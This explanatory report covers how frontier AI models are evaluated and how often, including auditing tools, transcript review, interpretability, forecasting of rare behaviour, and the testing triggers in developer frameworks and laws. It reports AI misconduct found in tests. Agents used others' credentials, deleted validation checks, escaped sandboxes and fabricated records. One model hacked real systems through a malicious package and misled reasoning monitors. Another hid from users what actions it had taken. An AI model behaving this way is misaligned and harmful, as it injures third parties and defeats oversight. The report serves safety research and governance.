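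Tests by the network and security company Cisco suggest that attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can adapt over several turns. Across 15 leading models, single malicious prompts succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, while multi-turn attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Cisco sells protection against such attacks, but its conclusion is plausible because an attacker who can react to refusals has more ways to succeed.

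A test can also measure the wrong thing, however long it is. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's argument that a model could get an excellent refusal rate by declining every question about suicide, even though refusing to engage with someone in crisis is itself a failure. Anthropic wants evaluators to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

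### Automated auditors

Automated auditors use simulated users to test a model in many situations at once. Anthropic has released two open-source tools for this. In one of them, Petri, an evaluator gives an auditor model a short description of what to investigate. The auditor invents a scenario, plays the user, simulates the results of any tools, and adapts to what the tested model does, sometimes for 30 turns. Another model then scores the transcripts for signs of misconduct, so that people can read the worst ones first.

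With Bloom, released in December 2025, the evaluator names one behaviour and the tool generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. Bloom is therefore better than Petri for following up on a finding, but worse for exploring. *Three Behavioral Evals on Claude's Medical Safety* reports that Anthropic's first Bloom benchmarks covered sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and a model's bias in favour of itself, but not medical safety. The paper therefore had to define three new behaviours, including whether Claude repeats false medical claims planted in its instructions.

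OpenAI gives its auditor agents a lot of compute and lets them change both the task and the environment between attempts. The agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that were in the way, trying to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data, and making up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI checks such findings and turns those that expose a gap into fixed tests.

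An auditor that can keep changing the situation may eventually produce misconduct under conditions that would never occur in practice, so its success rate does not show how often users would see the behaviour. It can also miss behaviour, because it tends to try scenarios a language model would generate, and because the tested model may notice that the tools and documents are fake and behave differently. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only about the kinds of situation the auditor tried.

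### Reading what has already happened

Evaluators can search the transcripts of earlier tests for unplanned behaviour. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

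The search had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting files for METR, staff found that more runs had had internet access, and among them was a fourth incident from January. It had been in the records for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the review to 481 million transcripts:

| Stage | Transcripts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| First scan | 481 million | Software looks for signs of internet access, such as web addresses |
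| Second scan | 9.2 million (1.9%) | Claude reads each transcript |
| Result | 4 incidents | The same four, and none of similar severity besides |

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

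On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a related incident in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The configuration error therefore cannot fully explain this kind of conduct.

Machine reading makes a review of this size possible, but it has weaknesses. The first scan looked for internet access, so it could not find misconduct confined to a sandbox. Machine readers can also be misled by false statements in a transcript. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors took this as true. In the Hugging Face case, noze reports that 7% of the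 transcripts METR's team examined were spoofed.

Reviewers should check transcripts against records that the model could not have edited, such as network logs kept on another machine. They should also have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the software did not flag. If a reader finds no problems in a sample of 300, the true rate of problems among the unflagged transcripts is probably below 1%. Across hundreds of millions of transcripts, a rate below 1% could still mean a great many incidents.

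### Comparing the internals of two models

The methods so far all depend on a model misbehaving while someone is watching. Researchers can also look for changes inside the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. Run the same prompts through the model before and after training.
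2. Rank the features by how much stronger or weaker they have become.
3. Read the texts that activate the most changed features, to work out what each represents.
4. Turn a feature up or down artificially and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did this with four open models that they had fine-tuned to produce emergent misalignment. The training had strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the characters people ask models to play in jailbreaks, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and adjusting features in the misaligned models returned them to nearly normal.

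*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a "toxic persona" feature that separated misaligned models from normal ones. Sometimes the feature signalled a problem before the researchers' ordinary tests found any bad answers, so evaluators can learn that something has changed before they know which question would reveal it. A model's internal activity may also help evaluators choose questions. Zhang and colleagues found that this activity on a question, measured before the narrow training, helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards.

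These studies compared models with fine-tuned copies of themselves, and the researchers knew there was something to find. Two generations of frontier models may differ in thousands of ways, most of them harmless. If a developer trained the new model from scratch, its features may not match those of the old one. People also have to interpret the features, and a stronger sarcasm feature could just mean the model has become funnier. The method requires access to the weights, which few outside evaluators have.

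### Behaviour too rare for a test

Some behaviour is so rare that a test of ordinary size will probably miss it, even if the test contains the right kind of question. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 queries. The chance that a test of 10,000 queries contains no example is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

The test therefore misses the behaviour about 90% of the time. If people then use the model 100 million times, it will show the behaviour about 1,000 times. Evaluators would need about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in advance.

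Monitoring real use provides far more data. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, Claude receives a short hidden instruction to report whether the conversation involved a harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

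Even a 1% false-positive rate is a problem when the behaviour is rare, because it produces about a million false alarms in 100 million conversations. If 1,000 of those conversations were real cases and the monitor caught 94% of them, fewer than one in a thousand flagged conversations would be real. People can read only a small share of the flagged conversations, so ranking them by priority matters as much as the detection rate. The method is also designed to detect misuse by users, and a model that hides its own misconduct could not be relied on to report it.

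### Forecasting from the worst queries

A behaviour that appears in an average of one in 100,000 responses might be equally likely on every query, or it might appear every time on one query in 100,000 and never on the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) found that much of the risk often comes from a few queries that are unusually likely to produce the behaviour, and uses this to forecast what will happen at a scale too large to test.

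The first step is to measure each query's elicitation probability, the share of the model's answers to that query that show the behaviour. Evaluators who sample one answer per query usually see only passes, but with hundreds of answers per query they may find that one query elicits the behaviour 1% of the time and another 0.01%.

The next step is to see how the probability for the worst query grows as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score:

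ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, in many cases, the highest scores will rise in a straight line as the number of queries, *n*, increases on a logarithmic scale:

ψ(n) = A + B ln n

They estimate *A* and *B* from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. The value of −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. A straight line in ψ means that −ln *p* falls by a third every time the number of queries increases tenfold.

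| Queries | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% (forecast) |

An evaluator who took one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would probably have seen nothing wrong. The forecast is that a million queries will include at least one that produces the behaviour about a quarter of the time.

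Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings with such requests, 72% were. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the worst ones.

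Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast power-seeking and self-preservation with some success, but only on multiple-choice questions, which may not show what an agent would do.

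The forecasts assume that people will send the same kinds of query after release as the evaluators used in the test. Attackers adapt, and customers find new uses, so real risks may be higher. The ten worst queries can also be unrepresentative by chance. The researchers checked the forecasts only for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the test used, whereas popular models receive billions of queries a day.

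The method can estimate how common a known behaviour will become, but someone has to discover the behaviour first. It therefore works best as a follow-up to red teaming, auditing or transcript review.

### What to do after a surprise

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving the leading developers' agents. Some agents did things their users had not wanted, some escaped from a test environment, and others fabricated results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. When a search or an accident turns up something new, evaluators should take four steps:

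1. Preserve the record. Save the full transcript, the checkpoint, the harness, all settings and the network logs before anyone repairs the environment.
2. Reproduce the behaviour. Restart the model from different points in the transcript and change one thing at a time.
3. Estimate its rate. Run the situation many times, with variations, and report the interval as well as the average.
4. Turn it into a standing test, and run that test on every new model.

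Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents shows why one transcript is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. In July, the company said its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that the company should not have relied so much on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

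Reruns were also less reassuring about an internal research model that had broken into outside systems. In the original run, the model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but in most of the reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

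Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario to estimate how often models would take a severely harmful action. Mythos 5 was willing to do so in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems.

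The company has added several standing tests, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Before the incidents, it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and set a goal they could not reach by permitted means. On 24 November it announced another test, Siren, which gives agents routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful just outside. An agent that escapes enters a second sandbox with no connection to the real world.

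Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models looked or reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of them. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, this fell to about 2% or less. Actual misuse of what lay outside was rarer in most models:

| Model | Scenarios with misuse |
|---|---|
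| Claude Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 models and Claude Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% |

Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that these rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the models and switched off its products' usual protections. The comparison between models is more informative and suggests a large improvement. Part of that improvement may be specific to scenarios like these, since Anthropic gave the newer models extra training against breaking rules during autonomous work. The more closely such training resembles a test that is reused, the less a good score reveals about other situations, so evaluators should hold some scenarios back and write new ones for each generation of models.

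## When current policies and laws require an assessment

A capability assessment goes out of date when someone trains the model further, gives it better tools or finds a new way to use it. Safety frameworks and laws therefore name triggers, which are events or quantities that make a new assessment due. There are five main kinds:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | Gains from more training, including during a run | Better tools and prompts, and skills that need little extra training |
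| Elapsed time | Gradual improvement in the way people use an unchanged model | Sudden gains between two dates |
| A new stage of development | Risks from giving the model wider access inside the company | Gains while the model stays at one stage |
| A release | Risks from public access | Anything the model does before release, and updates the developer considers minor |
| An incident or new evidence | Problems that no test anticipated | Problems that nobody has noticed |

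A developer can work out before training begins when a compute trigger will apply, but the assessments will be unevenly spaced. Suppose a new model will be trained at a steady rate over 80 days, ending with 16 times the effective compute of the last model assessed. If every fourfold increase makes an assessment due, the first falls on day 20 and the second on day 80. The model then goes without an assessment for the last 60 days of training, when it is most capable.

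Compute has also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. OpenAI said in April 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It built more automated tests to keep up, and still used slower expert-led studies to check that those tests measured the right things.

A time limit needs no measurement, and outsiders can easily see whether a developer has kept to it. But a model that gains an ability the day after a quarterly assessment can go almost three months before the next one. A time limit also makes developers retest models that have not changed.

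A rule that requires an assessment after an incident depends on how it defines "incident". In their voluntary practices of October 2026, the US agencies also defined a "near-miss", an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Near-misses matter because an escape attempt that a firewall blocks is as informative about the model as one that succeeds. The newsletter thezvi criticised OpenAI's draft guidelines for training for not treating an attempt as an incident if something had blocked it.

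### What developers have promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes the key qualification that they would do so "as appropriate, before and during training". Four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

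Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, required the company to test for the next level of dangerous ability after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late.

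Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its policy was more flexible. The company first made a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, and had to do a full assessment only if it was. A model met this description if its results on automated tests had improved as much as would be expected from a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

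Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. It now centres on risk reports, which cover the company's models together and come out every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it has to explain how the new model changes the analysis.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set numerical testing intervals at first and later dropped them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version sets no interval. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier, and updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. Because a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, OpenAI also has to test models before they are finished, but the framework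 leaves the timing to the company.

Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to assess its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions instead use an alert threshold, a test score set low enough that a model scoring below it should not reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or lower the threshold.

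Meta's framework of February 2025 is less specific about timing. Meta typically repeats its evaluations when a model is near or at the end of training. The results can lead Meta to stop a release or, at the most serious risk level, further development.

| Developer and version | What makes an assessment due | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold increase in effective compute | Three months |
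| Anthropic, October 2024 | A notably more capable model | Six months of accumulated improvements |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Release of a significantly more capable model | A risk report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A planned release, a major internal agent or an unexpectedly capable update | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests with an alert threshold | Flexible, shorter if progress speeds up |
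| Meta, February 2025 | A model near or at the end of training | None |

Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic's policy, for example, had reached version 3.3 by autumn 2026. Anyone checking whether a developer kept its promises needs the version that applied on the day of the decision.

The companies had a good reason to drop fixed multiples of training compute, since so much progress now comes from sources other than compute. But an outsider with a rough estimate of a model's training compute could tell whether it had increased fourfold. The developer itself judges whether a model is "significantly more capable", usually from results that nobody else has seen.

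### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a schedule based on what a model can reach. It has three stages, and a model needs a safety review to move to the next:

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes with no live internet access. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet know how the model tends to behave.
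2. **Internal deployment.** Staff use the model for practical work. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, this can give the model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding systems.
3. **External deployment.** Customers and the public get access.

At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the model and its safeguards together are safe enough for the planned access. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusion, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

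These reviews cover internal use, which a release trigger misses, but not a model that becomes much more capable while still in research. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed closing that gap by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. According to thezvi, the guidelines call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for written dissents describing how the run might go wrong. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on the framework that would make such steps standard.

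### How firm the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from omitting steps that at least one competitor had already taken.

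Several of the weaknesses affect when assessments happen. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification, and Stelling and colleagues recommended publishing change logs so that outsiders could tell whether a revision corrected a mistake or weakened a commitment.

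As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, the grades measure what companies wrote, and a company may test more often than it promises. They also acknowledge that aviation is a demanding comparison, since that industry has had decades to develop its methods. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. The finding about vague wording has become more important since then, because new laws turn a developer's promises into legal duties.

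### Duties to test and duties to report

The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest legal duty to test. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs.

A developer can show that it complies with the Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives the timing in more detail. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the European market. During development, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, based for example on compute, time or stage of development. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and they update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as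 when a model has not changed. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to reconsider its reports on this schedule, and to revise them sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This provision sets a schedule for the summaries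 but not for testing.

SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

| Law | Duty to test | Duty to report | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Yes | Model reports and serious incidents, to the AI Office | Before release, at chosen trigger points, and a report update at least every six months for the most capable models |
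| California, SB 53 | To the extent that the developer's own framework promises it | Framework and model reports to the public, risk summaries and incidents to the state | At each release, with summaries every three months by default |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California, with incidents due within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much as in California | Adds an audit | Audits every year from 2028 |

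*Trust but Verify* defends the Californian approach, partly because companies hold most of the technical expertise. It argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules made now could lock in ineffective practices, while requiring disclosure produces evidence for better rules later. The report also argues that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

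As a side effect, this approach gives companies a reason to avoid exact schedules. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises tests every three months and finishes three days late, as Anthropic once did, might be in violation. Promising tests "as appropriate" largely avoids that risk. The incentive is weaker for the largest companies, for which $1 million is a small sum.

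The United Kingdom has no such law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release. The committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including weak controls on training and internal use and no power to halt a deployment. American guidance is also voluntary. The October 2026 practices recommend a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, according to the National Law Review.

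### Fixed and flexible frequency

Rules that depend on capability concentrate the work on the models most likely to be dangerous. Google DeepMind's alert threshold is the most direct example, since faster progress can bring the next test forward. Anthropic's 2024 policy required only a quick check for a model that had hardly improved. The EU Code sets a six-month limit but applies it only to a developer's most capable models. In its first year, AISI similarly concentrated its testing on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models.

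Under these rules, a developer has to take a measurement to know whether one is due. Fixed schedules avoid this problem. They include Anthropic's 2023 three-month limit, its current cycle of risk reports, California's quarterly summaries and Illinois's annual audits. All but the first apply to documents or audits, so a developer could meet them on time without running a new capability test. Readers of such a report should check the date of each test result as well as the date on the cover.

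The most dependable schedule combines a capability trigger with a time limit, so that an assessment still happens if the trigger fails. The right time limit depends on how fast AI is progressing.

### Risks that arise before release

On 12 October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* said that recent progress had outpaced several practices used to manage frontier AI, particularly because risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI plans to work with developers on better technical practices, which could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements.

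If AISI is right, a test just before release comes too late for some of the most serious risks, because the model could already have caused harm while running thousands of tasks in training or after staff gave it access to company systems. The test can still prevent harm by customers, who do not yet have the model.

The incidents of 2026 support AISI's claim. The attack on Hugging Face began in a hacking test inside OpenAI, and the model that reached the internet on 20 September was still in training. ITHome reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. OpenAI has since built a control room that can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

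Unreleased models may also be the most capable. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* cites an Axios report that some models inside OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than those on sale. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, and that it had delayed pre-training one recent model to strengthen security.

Earlier tests are not enough if they do not cover the ways a new model can fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods, which a limited number of staff had begun to use. It failed in new ways that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so the company paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reports that the company had restored limited use by 22 July. The model's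 persistence, which had helped it with difficult mathematics, also gave it more opportunities to take actions that users did not want.

In that case, running the same evaluations a month earlier would presumably have made no difference, because the failures appeared only when the model worked on long, real tasks. Limited internal use was in effect the first good test, and monitoring made it possible to learn from the failures. Developers should therefore treat the start of internal use as a separate reason to assess a model, give access to a few people at first, and plan another assessment after the first weeks of use.

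Testing during development can interrupt an expensive training run, and an unfinished checkpoint may behave differently from the final model. Developers can limit these problems by using low-compute tests as leading indicators throughout training and keeping full assessments for when the model gains new access or an indicator rises sharply.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The reasons came from internal testing ahead of the planned release. thezvi quotes an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. She said that the new model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects:

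- It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken.
- It exceeded its authority more often. It pressed on with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Both are faults of propensity. A capability assessment that tested only whether the model could help with weapons or hacking would not have found them, and a more capable model with the same safeguards might have passed as easily as GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI could act on the results because it had run comparable tests on the previous model and could see that the scores had fallen.

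The case shows that a test before release can change a decision, even at a company under strong commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence that a safety framework can force a company to stop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A product that gives deceptive accounts of its work is hard to sell, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for the decision. A safety framework would face a harder test if a model that customers would love had crossed a threshold for biological weapons.

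The decision also applied only to the release. OpenAI said it hoped to build later GPT-6 models by putting the same base model through further reinforcement learning. Under the stages it described in November, each of those models will need a new review before staff can use it for practical work, and another before the public can.

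## Working out how often to assess from the speed of progress

A time limit on assessments should depend on how soon a developer's next models could reach the threshold. If an ability grows at a steady exponential rate, evaluators can estimate this with a simple rule. The rule is original arithmetic and does not come from any company's framework:

time left = D × log₂(threshold ÷ current level) − testing time − safeguard time − margin

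*D* is the doubling time, and the logarithm is the number of doublings between the current level and the threshold. The result is the latest time to start the next assessment if the developer wants safeguards in place before a model crosses the threshold.

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 12 hours and the threshold is 40 hours. The gap is log₂(40/12), or 1.74 doublings. Suppose also that testing takes 14 days, safeguards take 60 days and the developer wants a margin of 30 days, for a total deduction of 104 days.

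| Doubling time | Days until a model reaches 40 hours | Days left after deductions |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 155 | 51 |
| 4 months (122 days) | 212 | 108 |
| 7 months (212 days) | 368 | 264 |

The deductions make the choice of doubling time more important. The slowest rate gives 2.4 times as much time as the fastest before the deductions, and five times as much after them.

### How the interval shrinks near the threshold

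Each doubling of the current level removes one doubling time from the result. With a doubling time of four months, the same threshold and the same deductions give:

| Current horizon | Days until a model reaches 40 hours | Days left after deductions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 456 | 352 |
| 6 hours | 334 | 230 |
| 12 hours | 212 | 108 |
| 20 hours | 122 | 18 |
| 24 hours | 90 | None (14 days late) |

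The time left reaches zero at about 22 hours. At that point, the developer should start work on the safeguards without waiting for another test. This calculation gives an alert threshold like Google DeepMind's. With an 89-day doubling time, the threshold falls to about 18 hours because the model improves more while the developer prepares.

Waiting until the last permitted day is risky. If progress were twice as fast as assumed, a model would reach the 40-hour threshold after 106 days, and a developer who waited 108 days would start testing two days after that. Testing after 54 days, half the time left, would leave 52 days before the model reached the threshold. That is still less than the 74 days needed for testing and safeguards, but the developer could restrict access in the meantime.

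If progress stays on trend, this halving rule sets the next three intervals between assessments at 54, 27 and about 14 days. The last interval is only as long as the test itself, so the developer should then move on to safeguards.

### Where the three rates come from

The seven-month rate comes from METR's original time-horizon study, by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, and found that frontier models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They already suspected that progress had sped up in 2024.

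The 89-day doubling time comes from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and covers only the period since 2024. The same release gives 131 days for the period since 2023 and 196 days for a series that goes back to 2019, so most of the difference comes from the starting date. The tasks also matter, since the older task suite gave 109 days for the period since 2024. METR published an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate but none for the 89-day estimate, which is based on fewer models.

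AISI estimated the four-month doubling time from METR's 80% time horizons since late 2024. It calculated 4.2 months without Claude Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. METR's November 2026 update gives about 3.6 months, according to a press account that Faisal relays.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, points to a similar pace. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that Epoch estimates progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. These figures imply a doubling every 4.3 months on Epoch's index and every 3.7 months on OpenAI's version. The check is only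 partly independent, because the five-point conversion comes from models that METR tested.

Two releases in 2026 also fit the middle rate. The reported horizon rose from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, to about a work week for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The gap of roughly seven months is close to the predicted 212 days, although the match is partly luck because both figures are rough. OpenAI's staff had Astra at least four weeks before customers did, so a developer should count from the day a model becomes available inside the company.

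Four months is a reasonable central estimate for planning in late 2026, and 89 days is a cautious one. The seven-month rate includes years when progress was slower.

### When the rate itself changes

The rule assumes a constant doubling time, but AI may now be speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation published on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

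If a four-month doubling time shortened by the same factor, the 212 days in the example would fall to about 111, leaving about a week after deductions. This is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because the four-month estimates already include some of the faster period. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so the reasons for the acceleration are also hard to judge from outside.

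In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how each model could help build the next one sooner, leaving developers less time to check each generation before it starts work on its successor.

Gradual acceleration affects long forecasts most. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 212 days would fall only to 203, but a model five doublings below the threshold would reach it in 500 days instead of 610. The rule is therefore least reliable when it gives a long interval, so a developer should also set a fixed maximum.

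### Converting a compute rule into months

The same logarithms show how often a compute trigger would apply. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fourfold increase takes:

months = 12 × ln 4 ÷ ln *g*

This gives about 6 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and about 5 months if it grows 30-fold. Both growth rates are assumptions. Growth could be 15-fold if developers use five times as much computation each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, or 30-fold if algorithms become six times as efficient instead.

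Six months is too long in the example. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to about 35, far beyond the alert threshold of 22, before the compute trigger applied. Anthropic's 2023 policy also had a three-month time limit, which would have applied first.

A trigger based only on the amount of computation would be even worse. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so such a trigger would have missed it.

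### Errors in the current level

An error in the estimate of the model's current level also moves the deadline. If the true level is *f* times the estimate, the model reaches the threshold *D* × log₂ *f* days sooner, where *D* is the doubling time in days. ErnestScribbler found that errors in human completion times could change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, an error that large moves the deadline by about 147 days, more than the 108 days left in the example.

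The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was even wider, at 5 to 66 hours. A model at the lower end would be a year away from a 40-hour threshold, while one at the upper end would already have crossed it.

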